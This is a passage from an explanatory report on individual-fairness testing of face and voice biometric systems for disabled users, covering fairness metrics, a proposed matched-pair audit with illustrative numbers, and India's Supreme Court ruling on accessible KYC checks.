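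This is a serious obstacle for disability. Photographs of the same people before and after the onset of facial paralysis would make good comparable groups, but few such collections exist, and the photographs in them would also differ in age, lighting and camera. Paralysis on the left, paralysis on the right and scarring may each shift an embedding in a different direction. The developer needs examples of each, and removing each extra direction from the metric can also remove some relevant information.

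When a data set records the protected trait, a model can learn the sensitive direction from the data. Yurochkin and colleagues trained a simple model to predict gender from the other features in a US income data set, then treated the direction it had learned as sensitive. Doing the same for disability would require disability labels, and using a single direction for "disabled" would repeat the error of pooling different disabilities.

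Their training method, SenSR, then makes the system follow the metric. For each training example, the program searches for an altered version that maximises

loss − λ × d²

where λ sets the price of moving away from the original. Changes along the sensitive directions are free because they add nothing to d, so the search finds changes of that kind that the system handles badly. The system then trains on these altered examples. On the income data, the share of cases that got the same prediction when only "husband" changed to "wife" rose from 84.8% to 93.4%. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to high and low earners, fell from 82.9% to 78.9%.

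Taking distances straight from an existing model skips the decision about which differences between people matter. Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Metric-Fair Prompting*. They paired medical exam questions by the similarity of their text embeddings and told a language model to treat similar questions consistently. The model's accuracy on the exam questions rose from 68% to 84%, but this does not measure fairness to patients. If two patient descriptions differed only in the words "uses a wheelchair", the embedding would assign some distance to that difference whether or not it was clinically relevant.

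### Objections to any metric

Fleisher raises the most basic objection, that the argument is circular because the tester must decide which differences can fairly justify different treatment before applying the rule. On this view, choosing a metric only turns the dispute about fairness into a dispute about which differences should count, and a company that chooses its metric after seeing the results can make almost any system pass.

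Mukherjee and colleagues reply that in many areas people agree about fairness more than they disagree, so a metric can at least address the biases that everyone recognises. That is plausible for names in a sentiment program, but the students in Jung and colleagues' study disagreed widely about criminal defendants. Ilvento thinks disagreement is useful, because judges who argue about a specific pair may be more likely to reach a decision than people who argue about fairness in general. Her reply is good, provided somebody fixes and publishes the metric before the test. Disagreement is also less of a problem for a login than for hiring or rewards, where people disagree about what they want to reward.

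Prejudice among the judges is harder to address. Ilvento's results assume a judge without explicit bias, and she leaves open how to choose one. Mankoff and colleagues worry that when untrained crowd workers label emotions in pictures of disabled people, the workers' mistakes become part of the data. To detect hidden bias, Ilvento suggests asking a judge whether a sensitive feature should affect the answer. If the judge says no, the system can ask other judges the same question with that feature removed or altered, and check whether the answers change. This would work less well for disability than for a single recorded trait, since an employment gap or a slow test time could also reveal a disability.

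The metric also depends on how the tester combines judgements. Suppose three judges rate the distance between a disabled applicant and a non-disabled one as 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.4, which would allow quite different treatment. If the tester uses the smallest distance instead, one judge who recognises the two as comparable is enough to protect the applicant. Ilvento proposes this rule only for small disagreements and would have judges discuss large ones, because they may reflect differences in expertise. The third judge, for example, might be the only one who has used a screen reader.

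Removing every trace of disability can also remove the information needed to accommodate it. A system that cannot detect that someone uses a screen reader cannot offer them more time. Giving the woman with facial paralysis the same blink prompt as everyone else would not help her either. Ilvento raises the related concern that if a metric makes distances too small, it can force a system to treat people alike when they need different treatment.

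A metric can ignore a difference without the system losing the information, although the objection is right about deleting data. In the sentiment experiment, removing the sensitive directions from the data left a racial gap of 1.00, while SenSR, which kept the data and changed the training, reduced it to 0.30. On the income data, Mukherjee and colleagues found that a system that kept gender as an input was slightly more accurate than one that discarded it. It also gave matching predictions for husbands and wives in 96.6% of cases, compared with 93.3% for the other system. However, it did slightly worse when they varied gender and race together, and they still recommended leaving gender out.

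For a login, the tester can compare people's chances of getting in and let the prompts differ. Under this metric, an app that offers the woman a passive liveness check still treats her similarly. Jung and colleagues' one-sided constraint is also useful, because a rule that a disabled person must do at least as well as someone else leaves room for extra help.

### How much difference to allow

Even with an agreed metric, the result of an audit depends on how much difference in treatment the tester tolerates. Ding, Zang and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* that some audits derive this tolerance from distances between the tested model's internal representations. A model whose representations are further apart then gets a looser limit, and can look fairer without treating people more alike.

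Suppose two systems each have one pair of similar users to check.

| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in the two users' scores | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Tolerance derived from the system itself | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Excess over its own tolerance | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Excess over a shared tolerance of 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

X looks better when each system sets its own limit, but Y is better by a common standard.

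Ding and colleagues measured this effect in models that make several predictions from hospital records. On one data set, the tolerances derived from four training methods ranged from 0.275 to 0.416. On another, switching to a fixed tolerance of 0.06 moved one method from last to first among seven. The new ranking is fragile because the average excesses of the first two methods, 0.300 and 0.307, differed by no more than the variation between runs, and each was run only three times. The audit also picked patients at random without checking that they were similar, and compared scores for different medical predictions, such as one patient's risk of death and another's length of stay, so it is better evidence about tolerances than about fairness to individuals.

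Ding and colleagues recommend choosing the tolerance once, from a reference set of pairs, and using it for every system in the comparison. The tester should report where the tolerance came from, how the pairs were sampled, and how accurate each system was. A fixed tolerance makes the comparison consistent but can still be the wrong one, and Ding and colleagues leave that choice to people who know the field. Reporting results at two or three tolerances would show whether the ranking of systems depends on the tolerance chosen.

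Testers often set a second limit on how close two people must be before the audit compares them. Suppose a woman with facial paralysis gets into her account 60% of the time, and the nearest user, at a distance of 0.08, gets in 98% of the time. An audit that compares only people within 0.05 of each other will leave her out and report no violation, while one with a limit of 0.10 will find the problem. Unless the metric discounts the effects of their impairments, people with rare impairments tend to be far from everyone else, so a strict limit excludes them first. Testers should therefore report how many people had nobody close enough to be compared with, and which impairments those people had if they were willing to say.

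## Running an individual-fairness test on a biometric system

A face login avoids much of this difficulty because every genuine user has the same claim to get in. The distance between any two of them is therefore zero, and nobody is too unusual to compare with anyone else. Fairness then depends on how much rejection rates vary from person to person.

The audit below is a proposal, not an established procedure. It takes its fairness rule from Dwork and colleagues and its method of counting errors for each person from speaker recognition. It combines them by treating all genuine users as equally entitled to be accepted, which a bank or regulator could dispute. The audit's numbers are invented. Published individual-fairness tests of biometric systems with disabled volunteers are hard to find, and there may be none.

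### Equal entitlement

Individual fairness limits the gap between two people's chances of acceptance to the distance d between them. If d is zero for every pair of genuine users, they must all have the same chance.

The case for a distance of zero rests on the purpose of the decision, which is to let in people who own the account. Dwork and colleagues wanted the metric to reflect the truth about people where it is known. A tester knows whether a volunteer owns the account, whereas an employer cannot know an applicant's true merit. A steady hand or a working eyelid helps the system identify someone but has no bearing on whether that person should get in.

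This choice also removes the conflict between individual and group fairness. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) warns that enforcing individual fairness alone could widen the gaps between groups. That can't happen if every genuine user has the same chance, because every group, however it is defined, then has that chance too. Real systems meet the rule only roughly, so group results are still worth checking.

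A bank might object that it wants stricter checks on accounts that hold more money. The tester can then compare users with the same type of account. A second objection is that some people fail because they ignore the instructions. The tester can reasonably count only attempts made in good faith, but staff must not judge good faith by the result, because a woman who cannot close her left eye may seem to be ignoring the prompt.

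No system will give everyone exactly the same chance, so the tester has to set a tolerance in advance, such as 10 percentage points, along with a maximum rejection rate.

Genuine users are also equally entitled to protection from impersonation. If a stranger has a one in 10,000 chance of getting into most accounts but a one in 20 chance of getting into one particular account, that account's owner is worse off even if the system never rejects them. The test therefore has to measure both a rejection rate and an impersonation rate for each person.

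### Why the matcher cannot supply the metric

If d comes from the matcher's own score for how alike two faces are, the system is tested against its own output. Suppose the matcher puts a woman with facial paralysis at a distance of 0.7 from the nearest other user, whom it accepts 98% of the time. The system could then accept her as little as 28% of the time and still satisfy the rule.

The opposite error, which is just as bad, occurs when the matcher puts people with the same condition close together. An audit of near neighbours will then mostly compare them with one another, so it will show no violation if the system rejects them all equally often. Anyone who fails at the camera or the liveness check has no match score for the audit to use.

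Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues (2020), in *Post-comparison mitigation of demographic bias in face recognition using fair score normalization*, did build a method on individual fairness with similarity taken from the matcher. This is the fair score normalisation that Brown and Russell later compared with their own method. A program sorts face embeddings into 100 clusters and finds the threshold that gives each cluster a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1%. It then adjusts the score s for two images:

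new score = s − ½ × [(t₁ − t) + (t₂ − t)]

Here t₁ and t₂ are the thresholds of the clusters the two images fall in, and t is the threshold for everyone. In one of their examples, a genuine pair scores 0.4, both images come from a cluster with a threshold of 0.3, and t is 0.6. The new score is 0.7, so the system now accepts the pair.

On one data set, the best threshold ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across clusters, which is a good argument against using a single threshold. The method also reduced differences between men and women by up to 82.7%. But although Terhörst and colleagues based the method's design on individual fairness, they tested it for group fairness, measuring how much error rates varied between gender, age and ethnic groups. They did not look at disability.

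### Systems that infer a trait

Equal entitlement does not work for systems that infer something about a person, because the correct answer differs from person to person. An age estimator that returned 30 for everyone would treat all users identically but be useless. The metric therefore has to define which differences between people justify different answers.

The distance between two people is fairly easy to define for age, since it is zero if they were born in the same year. Rondina, Vinci and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome*, tested two commercial products on 200 pictures of people with Down syndrome and 200 of people without it. Age accuracy was about the same for both groups, at 52% and 45% with Amazon's product and 48% and 49% with Clarifai's. But Clarifai's product placed some people with Down syndrome in their twenties and thirties in the ranges 3–9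 or 10–19, while its errors for the other group more often placed people in their fifties and sixties between 20 and 39. Only the first kind of error could stop an adult from buying something with an age limit. Comparing people of the same true age would reveal that error, which the accuracy rates don't show.

Attention is harder to test. Suppose a school's software rates how closely pupils follow a lesson, and one pupil has an impairment that limits facial movement. If d included facial movement or direction of gaze, the software could give this pupil a low rating and still pass the test. The tester needs evidence of attention that the impairment does not affect, such as answers to questions about the lesson, given in whatever way suits each pupil. Two pupils with equally good answers should then get similar ratings. Testers cannot check a system for individual fairness if they have no independent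 measure of the trait it rates, and that is a good reason not to use the system for decisions about people.

### People whom a system keeps failing

Biometric researchers have studied differences between individual users for decades, mostly as a question of performance. In *Sheep, Goats, Lambs and Wolves*, Doddington, Liggett and colleagues (1998) named types of speakers in a US government evaluation of voice recognition after animals. Sheep are the ordinary majority, goats are hard to recognise, lambs are easy to impersonate, and wolves are good at impersonating others. In *The Biometric Menagerie*, Yager and Dunstone (2010) added four types based on both a person's genuine and impostor scores, and proposed evaluating systems by user type instead of by statistics for all users combined. *How Unique Is a Face* (2021) defines the four added types as follows.

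| | Easy to imitate | Difficult to imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to recognise | Chameleon | Dove |
| Difficult to recognise | Worm | Phantom |

The names are unkind when applied to disabled people. They also place the difficulty entirely in the person, when it arises from the interaction between the person and the system. The distinction is still useful, because a lower threshold would help a "phantom" with little loss of security but would expose a "worm" to more impostors.

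To rule out other explanations, Doddington and colleagues used only women's voices and one type of microphone. They ranked all the genuine scores for the 39 speakers with at least five test recordings, and found that some speakers' recordings ranked lower than chance would explain, at the 1% significance level.

Their most striking result is that the quarter of speakers who were hardest to recognise accounted for 75% of the misses. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the system missed only 1% of at most 535 genuine trials, so the 75% may well be three misses out of four. The researchers also seem to have ranked the speakers on the same trials whose misses they counted, which would concentrate some of the misses in that quarter by chance alone. They thought distinct types of speaker were unlikely and expected a continuum.

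Later studies cast doubt on whether the same people stay hard to recognise. Paone, Biswas and colleagues found "very weak consistency" in people's types when conditions such as lighting varied (*Difficult imaging covariates or difficult subjects?*, 2011). A 2012 paper on iris recognition, also called *The Biometric Menagerie*, found that the boundaries between types shifted with the system's settings. *Can Facial Uniqueness be Inferred from Impostor Scores?* (2013) reports that pose, blur and noise also affect a person's impostor scores.

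Image conditions alone can have a large effect on recognition. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly face challenge problem*, Phillips, Beveridge and colleagues sorted pairs of frontal photographs into sets by difficulty, with the same people in every set. At an FMR of 0.1%, a baseline matcher recognised 98% of the pairs in the easy set and 80% in the middle one. The size of the drop partly reflects how they selected the pairs, but it cannot be due to differences between the people photographed.

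Under some definitions, a tester will always find problem users, even if everyone has the same chance of success. *Watchlist Risk Assessment using Multiparametric Cost and Relative Entropy* (2020), for example, labels the 2.5% of people with the lowest genuine scores as goats.

The best person-level evidence on impairments comes from a small study, *Quantifying the effect of speech pathology on automatic and human speaker verification*, which followed 12 people through surgery for tongue tumours and calculated an error rate for each. Less intelligible speakers had higher error rates, with a correlation of −0.87 between intelligibility and error rate. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues had found no such link, but they compared groups and left the analysis of individuals for later.

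The error rates also changed over time. For the six patients with mostly advanced tumours, the equal error rate was 1% when all the recordings came from before surgery. Adding recordings made within a month after surgery raised it to 6.35%, but using those from about six months after surgery instead raised it to only 3.5%.

The instability matters less to someone whose circumstances stay the same. A person who cannot blink, and whose only phone asks for a blink, will fail every day, even if they might do well on another device. For testers, the instability is a reason to spread each person's attempts over several days and more than one kind of lighting.

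### A matched-pair audit

Suppose a tester recruits 40 people with limited facial movement. The tester matches each of them with a person without an impairment who is the same sex, has a similar age and skin tone, uses the same model of phone, and enrolled equally long ago. Everyone tries to log in to their own account five times a day for ten days, making 50 attempts each. Anyone who cannot enrol stays in the audit with an acceptance rate of zero.

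If the distance between every pair of genuine users is zero, the tester could prove unequal treatment by comparing any two of the 80. Matching then helps the tester find the cause. If matched users differ in little except facial movement, age and phone model are unlikely to explain the gap.

| People | Number | Attempts accepted, each | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners without an impairment | 40 | 49 of 50 | 98% |
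| Most disabled partners | 32 | 49 of 50 | 98% |
| The other disabled partners | 8 | 4 of 50 | 8% |

Real results would be less tidy than this example. The average acceptance rate is 89% for all 80 people and 80% for the disabled partners, but no one in the audit has either rate. Both partners have the same rate in 32 pairs, and the disabled partner's rate is 90 percentage points lower in the other eight.

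Eight pairs out of 40 is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 36%. The interval is based on the 40 pairs, not the 4,000 attempts, and applies only to people like those recruited.

Comparing this system with another that accepts each disabled partner 80% of the time shows what the pairs add to the group average. Both systems accept the partners without an impairment 98% of the time.

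| Disabled partners | Failures spread evenly | Failures concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Average acceptance rate | 80% | 80% |
| Average gap within pairs | 18 points | 18 points |
| People who fail most attempts | 0 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Expected number still locked out after three tries | 0.3 | 6.2 |
| Pairs with a gap above 10 points | 40 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Pairs with a gap above 20 points | 0 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

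The last two rows show that a count of violations can mislead. At a tolerance of 10 points, the first system breaks the rule in every pair and looks five times as bad, although nearly everyone gets in by the third try. At 20 points, it has no violations. The tester should publish every person's acceptance rate, or at least a chart of the rates, alongside the number of violations. The row on three tries assumes that one person's attempts are independent, so it is probably too optimistic for the eight.

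After identifying the eight, the tester can use the logs to find where their attempts ended. If all eight stopped at the liveness check and none of them can close both eyes, the tester has a likely cause and can check it with new volunteers.

### Persistent failure or bad luck

A few people will always do worse than others by chance. To judge whether the spread is too large to be luck, the tester can compare it with what would happen if everyone had the same chance p. With m attempts each, the standard deviation of people's acceptance rates would be about

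√(p × (1 − p) / m)

For the 40 disabled partners, p is 0.8 and m is 50, so the standard deviation expected by chance is 5.7 percentage points. The actual standard deviation is 36 points. If everyone had an 80% chance of success on each attempt, only about one person in 5,000 would score 49 out of 50, but 32 of the 40 did.

The tester also needs a rule for flagging individuals. Suppose they flag anyone who fails at least six of their 50 attempts. If all 80 people had a true rejection rate of 2%, the tester would have about a 4% chance of flagging at least one of them. The rule would flag 95% of people whose true rate is 20%, but only 38% of those whose rate is 10%.

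Fifty attempts is a lot to ask of someone who tires easily. If each person made five attempts and the tester flagged anyone with three or more failures, the test would catch more than 99% of people whom the system rejects 92% of the time, but only about 6% of those it rejects 20% of the time. A short test is therefore enough to find people who are almost always rejected, and the tester can save the longer one for milder problems.

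Using the same attempts to pick out the worst performers and estimate their error rates exaggerates the problem. If all 80 people have a true rejection rate of 2%, about one of them will fail three or more of the first 25 attempts, a rate of at least 12%. That person will average 0.5 failures in the next 25 attempts. The tester should use the first half of the attempts to identify the worst performers and the second half to estimate their error rates. The eight people in the example would do equally badly in both halves.

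A bank could run a version of this check on its own logs without knowing who is disabled. If 100,000 customers each logged in ten times and all had a 2% chance of rejection, the bank would expect fewer than one to be rejected five times or more. If 500 were, it would know that the rejections were not random. However, the logs leave out people who never enrolled or who gave up, and some of the rejected attempts will be by thieves. The bank could reduce the number of thieves' attempts it counts by including a rejection only if the customer then got in by another secure method on the same phone.

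### How matching can go wrong

The most damaging mistake is to match people on something that the impairment affects. Suppose the tester pairs each disabled volunteer with someone whose images have a similar quality score. A man whose tremor blurs his pictures gets a partner who also takes blurred pictures, the system rejects both, and the test shows no gap between them. The time taken, the number of retries and the match score are results of using the system, as response times were in Trewin's example, so they should not be used for matching.

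Matching too loosely can instead create a gap or distort its size. In the study by Rondina and colleagues, both products recognised the gender of 85% of males with Down syndrome, compared with 94% and 97% of other males. But the pictures of people with Down syndrome came from web searches and stock-photo sites, while the researchers chose the other pictures from the best images in a research collection of famous people. All the males with Down syndrome whom the products misclassified were children or adolescents. Differences in age or picture quality could therefore explain part of the gap. Pairing each boy with Down syndrome with a boy of the same age who doesn't have it, photographed in the same way, would have shown how much of the gap those differences explained.

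People who are hard to match tend to be left out of the analysis. If the tester couldn't find partners for five of the eight people who kept failing and excluded them, he or she would report a large gap in 3 of 35 pairs, or 9%, instead of 20%. Since equal entitlement doesn't depend on matching, the tester can keep unmatched volunteers and compare them with everyone else.

A partner may also have an impairment that nobody asked about. If that partner fails too, the pair shows no gap even though the system has locked both people out. Giving both partners the same short physical tasks would reveal the impairment, and publishing each person's failure rate would keep the failures visible. The tester must choose the pairs before seeing any results, because re-pairing people afterwards can shrink many of the gaps.

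### When the system learns the condition instead of the person

So far the audit has covered only rejection, but equal entitlement also includes protection from impostors. Mankoff and colleagues warned that a system may learn to recognise a disability instead of a person, and some evidence now supports this warning for faces.

In *Testing the Performance of Face Recognition for People with Down Syndrome*, Rathgeb, Ibsen and colleagues (2024) collected 1,058 images of 98 people with Down syndrome from YouTube videos and ran them through five face matchers, two of them commercial. They compared the scores with those from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and FRGCv2, a set taken under more controlled conditions. With all five matchers, the average score for pairs of different people with Down syndrome exceeded the threshold that gives a false match rate of 1% on CelebA.

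The published averages and standard deviations for one matcher, AdaFace, allow a rough estimate of how often it would falsely match two people with Down syndrome. A threshold of 0.20 gives a false match rate (FMR) of 0.1% on CelebA. Scores between different people with Down syndrome averaged 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If these scores are normally distributed, about 34% of the pairs would falsely match at that threshold, and about 18% would at the stricter threshold needed for the same FMR on FRGCv2. Both rates are more than a hundred times the intended 0.1%.

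Besides Down syndrome, the three collections differ in the cameras used and possibly in their mix of ages and ethnicities. A control group taken from similar videos would show how much these differences matter. Poor image quality is an unlikely explanation, because two quality-scoring programs rated the Down syndrome images about the same as CelebA's. Rathgeb and colleagues suggest that people with Down syndrome should not expect more false rejections, but their data cannot support this. All the pictures of each person came from a single video, so they could not measure false rejections properly.

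The same resemblance turns up in other genetic conditions. In *Computer face-matching technology using two-dimensional photographs accurately matches the facial gestalt*, Dudding-Byth, Baxter and colleagues (2017) tested whether software designed to recognise faces in security footage could help doctors diagnose rare syndromes. They gave it 1,600 pictures of people with one of ten syndromes, mixed with about 2,000 pictures of other people. For each picture, the software looked for the closest match from a different person. For Williams syndrome, the closest match had the same syndrome for 110 of 183 pictures, compared with 11 expected by chance. Across all ten syndromes, the closest match had the same syndrome for 983 of the 1,600 pictures, or 61%, compared with about 7% expected by chance.

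Matching the faces of people who share a syndrome is useful to a geneticist but a weakness in a login. However, the closest match in a collection may still fall below a login's threshold, and Dudding-Byth and colleagues removed the person's own pictures, so the software could not pick the right person. A security tester should leave those pictures in and count how often a stranger with the same syndrome gets a higher match score than they do.

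The evidence on voices looks less worrying. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues tested speakers against impostors with the same condition. Their result for dysarthria suggests that people with it are no easier to confuse with one another than healthy speakers are, at least for a system trained on such voices. Among the tongue-tumour patients, surgery lowered the scores between recordings of the same person much more than it changed the scores between different people.

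To test for the problem, the tester keeps the threshold the system uses in practice and calculates the false match rate separately for pairs who share the condition, pairs in which only one person has it, and pairs in which neither does. The pairs should be alike in age, sex and ethnicity. If only the first rate is high, the shared condition is probably the cause. Forty people with the same condition form 780 pairs, so a false match rate of 5% would produce about 39 false matches and be obvious. But even if no pair matched and the pairs were independent, the true rate could be nearly 0.4%, about 40 times a target of 0.01%.

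Photographs from before and after the onset of a condition allow a more direct test. Suppose a man's face after a stroke gets a similarity score of 0.35 against his own earlier photograph and 0.50 against a stranger with similar paralysis. The matcher is then giving more weight to the paralysis than to the features that identify him.

The harm from false matches between people with the same syndrome depends on how the system is used. A thief who picks up a phone is unlikely to share its owner's syndrome, although a sibling or a housemate in supported living might. Searches of a large database are riskier. Suppose a benefits office compares each new applicant with a million existing records, 500 of which belong to people with Down syndrome. If the false match rate is 1% between people with the syndrome and one in a million otherwise, an applicant with Down syndrome will get about five false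 matches from those 500 records and one from the rest. The office would almost certainly suspect the applicant of having enrolled before.

Raising the threshold for people with the condition would protect them from impostors but lock more of them out. To bring AdaFace's FMR for people with Down syndrome down to 0.1%, the threshold would have to rise from 0.20 to 0.48. If their genuine scores varied as much as the celebrities' do, with an average of 0.61 and a standard deviation of 0.18, the false non-match rate would go from about 1% to about 24%. Fair score normalisation could have the same effect automatically. A cluster of people with Down syndrome would have a high threshold, so the method would take 0.28 off every score in the cluster, including those of people trying to get into their own accounts. Terhörst and colleagues expected badly served groups to have low thresholds, which would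 raise their scores.

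## Deciding what to do when disabled users fail

The right remedy depends on which step people fail. Suppose the eight people who kept failing in the matched-pair audit all failed the liveness check. The bank could change the check, let people adjust it, offer another way to log in, or stop using face login. If the eight instead got low scores from the matcher, retraining it might help, but changing the blink prompt would not.

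### Changing the check

The simplest fix is to replace the blink prompt with a passive liveness check, so that nobody has to explain why they can't make a movement. But an attacker would no longer have to make a photograph or a mask blink. Passive checks also reject some genuine users, as the Home Office's kiosks did. Before switching, the bank should repeat its attack tests with photographs, masks and videos, and count how many genuine users the new check rejects.

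The bank could also keep asking for movements but let customers leave out those they cannot make. Suppose an app picks two different movements, in random order, from a list of five. That gives 5 × 4, or 20, possible sequences, so a thief's single prerecorded video has a 5% chance of matching. If a customer removes blinking from the list, 12 sequences remain and the chance rises to about 8%. Asking that customer for three movements would give 24 sequences and lower the chance to about 4%, but the third movement could be a burden for someone who tires easily. These figures apply only to prerecorded videos, and software that animates a stolen face in real time could follow any of the prompts.

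When a bank offers two checks, a thief will choose the weaker one. If fake faces pass the blink check 1% of the time and the alternative 3% of the time, an attack on any account that accepts both has a 3% chance of success, however few customers use the alternative. The bank could restrict the alternative to people who register for it, but then only they would bear the extra risk. They are as entitled to protection from impostors as anyone else, so it would be fairer to add a second safeguard, such as accepting the login only from the customer's own phone.

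To find out whether the change works, the tester should first bring back the eight people who failed. Even if all eight now get in, the true failure rate among people like them could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence, so the tester also needs new volunteers who cannot close both eyes. People who passed the old check should take part too, because a check that replaces blinking with a turn of the head can lock out somebody with a stiff neck.

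### Adapting settings, or retraining

Some settings can be changed for everyone with little downside. A longer time limit helps people who use screen readers or move slowly, and although it gives a thief more time, it doesn't allow more attempts. The tester can confirm the benefit by checking how many of the slowest users now finish.

Other settings have to fit the individual. A man whose face has changed since surgery may need to enrol again, perhaps several times as he heals. A thief who got past the bank's other checks once could also use re-enrolment to register a different face and keep access to the account. The bank should therefore ask for strong proof of identity at each new enrolment and alert the owner through a separate channel. The tester should follow people for several months, because a new template will nearly always work well on the day it is created.

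Lowering the matching threshold for one person will make the system reject them less often, but it may also let in more strangers. Before the bank lowers it, the tester should compare that person's template with photographs of many strangers, including people with the same condition. To show that the false match rate is below a target of 0.01%, the tester would need about 30,000 photographs and no matches. The tester can do this with an existing collection of ordinary faces, but there may not be 30,000 photographs of people with the same condition.

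Personal settings also create a record, and an account marked "no blink prompt" reveals something about its owner's health. The bank can reduce this disclosure by offering the setting to everyone without asking why they want it.

To retrain the matcher, the developer needs images or recordings from people with the impairment, who take on a privacy risk with no guarantee that retraining will make it work better for them. The tester should try the retrained matcher on people who are not in the training data, and measure each group's false matches as well as its false non-matches.

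### Offering another route

An alternative login route can serve people whom no version of the face login will accept. The bank needs to measure separately how many people complete this route, how long they take and whether they can do it without help, because a bank can easily provide a route that few people manage to use.

Suppose the eight people each try two alternatives to face login, half of them starting with one and half with the other.

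| | Video call with an agent | Visit to a branch |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Completed without a helper | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Typical time, with waiting and travel | 25 minutes | 2 hours |

Visiting the branch has a higher completion rate than the video call, but five people needed someone to go with them. The video call is faster and more private, but one person could not complete it. Offering both would serve all eight people, though even the video call takes far longer than a working face login.

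The completion rate also depends on whom the tester counts. If face login rejects 100 customers, and 40 of them find the video call and 36 finish it, the bank could report a completion rate of 90%, even though only 36% of the customers who needed the call got in.

Disabled users who fail should also end up with the same service as everyone else. The Reserve Bank of India's rules for commercial banks, the *Master Directions*, let a customer open a "small account" with a photograph and a signature or thumbprint made in front of a bank officer. The customer can generally hold no more than ₹50,000 in it and withdraw no more than ₹10,000 a month. The account is for anyone who cannot complete the normal checks, not specifically for disabled people. But a bank that gave disabled customers small accounts could report that they had all opened accounts, even though none had a full one.

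An easier route may also attract thieves, so the tester should test it with impostors. For example, a persuasive caller might talk an agent into skipping a step that software would not skip.

### The Indian judgment

India's Supreme Court considered these issues in *Pragya Prasun & Ors. versus Union of India & Ors*, a case about the "know your customer" (KYC) identity checks that companies must carry out on new customers. Justice Mahadevan (2025) decided two petitions together on 30 April 2025. Pragya Prasun and the others who brought the first petition had survived acid attacks that left them with facial disfigurement and severe eye burns. Companies asked them to blink for a "live photograph" to prove that a living person was in front of the camera. They could not blink, so they could not open a bank account or buy a SIM card.

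Amar Jain, a completely blind lawyer, brought the second petition. The apps gave him no guidance on how to line up his face with the camera or whether the light was good enough. Some displayed a code on the screen for the customer to read aloud, and some allowed 30 seconds to enter a one-time password. Blind customers could not tell the front of a document from the back when they photographed it. Many sign with a thumbprint, which the digital services did not accept. The central bank's rules also required banks to reject a video application if anyone was prompting the customer, so a blind person risked rejection for getting help from a relative.

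The petitioners told the court that people now needed digital KYC for pensions, insurance, scholarships, road-toll tags and many other services. They also said many companies refused to check documents offline, even when the rules required them to. Some sent blind customers to an office instead, which was little use when the company operated only online and had no office nearby.

None of the regulators defended the blink test in their replies. The central bank said that its rules did not require blinking and that bank officials could establish liveness by asking varied questions. The telecommunications department had not made blinking the only test either. The pensions regulator required a liveness check but left the method open, and the securities regulator listed nodding and facial expressions among the methods that firms used. The petitioners pointed out that no rule defined liveness,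 so companies had devised their own tests. The regulators had left the choice of test to the companies, and the companies chose tests that shut out the acid attack survivors.

The telecommunications case also shows that an alternative can be withdrawn. In December 2023 the department ordered phone companies to stop using paper KYC from 1 January 2024, partly to improve security. Prasun complained in February, and in March the department restored paper KYC, which requires no live photograph or blinking, for disabled customers.

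The court held that the right to digital access is "an intrinsic component of the right to life and liberty" under India's constitution. It also found that disabled people had a statutory right to demand accessible KYC, and issued 20 directions. The most important for biometric checks were these:

- The central bank must tell companies to adopt ways of checking liveness other than blinking, and make clear that they can enrol customers by video call without a blink.
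- Phone companies must keep the paper route.
- Companies must accept an image of a thumbprint in digital KYC.
- When accessibility problems cause a rejection, a human officer must be able to review it and override the software.
- Companies must undergo periodic accessibility audits and include blind people when they test new apps and features.
- Customer forms must record the type and percentage of each customer's disability, so that companies can make adjustments.

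Other directions covered helplines, a complaints procedure, staff training, captions, sign language, Braille and web accessibility standards. The court also told the authorities to let customers reuse a completed KYC check with other companies, which would spare disabled people from facing the same barrier again.

The directions have gaps that matter to testers. They require companies to test with blind people but not with people who have facial disfigurements, even though people with facial disfigurements brought the first petition. They do not require anyone to measure how many disabled people complete each check. Jain had asked the court to change the rule on prompting, but none of the 20 directions mentions it. Recording the type and percentage of a disability could help a bank offer the right adjustment, but it collects more than the bank needs. For a liveness check, it would be enough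 for a customer to say that they cannot blink.

Simte (2025) observes in *Access Denied?* that the judgment does not directly address manual workers whose fingerprints have worn away or older people whose irises no longer register. These people often lose access to food rations, pensions and wages from public employment schemes.

### What changed afterwards

On 14 August 2025, the Reserve Bank of India's *Compliance with Hon'ble Supreme Court Order dated April 30, 2025* (2025), a one-paragraph circular, instructed banks, lenders and payment companies to comply with the judgment. On the same day, the Reserve Bank of India (2025) amended its KYC rules with immediate effect. Under the amended rules, a liveness check used in a video application "shall not result in exclusion of person with special needs". Officers must also give proper thought to an application before rejecting it and record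 their reasons.

By the end of December 2025, the Reserve Bank of India's rules for commercial banks stated that blinking, smiling, frowning and similar gestures were "not mandatory" for a liveness check, and that banks must take account of a customer's special needs. This wording leaves some doubt about whether a bank may still ask for a blink if it offers an alternative. If it may, customers will depend on staff or software to tell them about the alternative.

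The rule on prompting still required banks to reject a video application if they observed "any prompting at the customer end", although their own agents could help the customer. A blind customer could get help from a bank's agent, where one was available, but might have his application rejected if his daughter told him to raise the phone. The rule is meant to stop fraudsters from coaching or coercing the person on camera. A bank could reduce that risk by letting the helper guide the camera while the customer answers the questions alone.

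The same rules contain a promising model for an alternative route. If someone who wants a government benefit can't authenticate electronically because of injury, illness or old age, the bank must identify them from documents instead. It must record each exception in a central database, with the reason and the name of the official who approved it, and auditors must inspect the database regularly. This could help some of the people Simte describes. The records would also show how often banks make exceptions and why, but not how many people gave up before a bank offered them one.

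Evidence from 2026 suggests that compliance is incomplete, at least for blind people. *SC warns Centre, UIDAI of contempt over lack of accessible Aadhaar authentication* (Mohanty, 2026) describes a Supreme Court hearing on 16 November. Jain had returned to court because many people with little or no sight still could not complete face authentication for Aadhaar, the national identity number, without help. He argued that depending on others took away their privacy and independence. The judges warned the government and the authority that runs Aadhaar that they could face contempt proceedings unless they explained what they had done and set a fixed timetable. People need Aadhaar authentication for welfare benefits, pensions, rations and banking.

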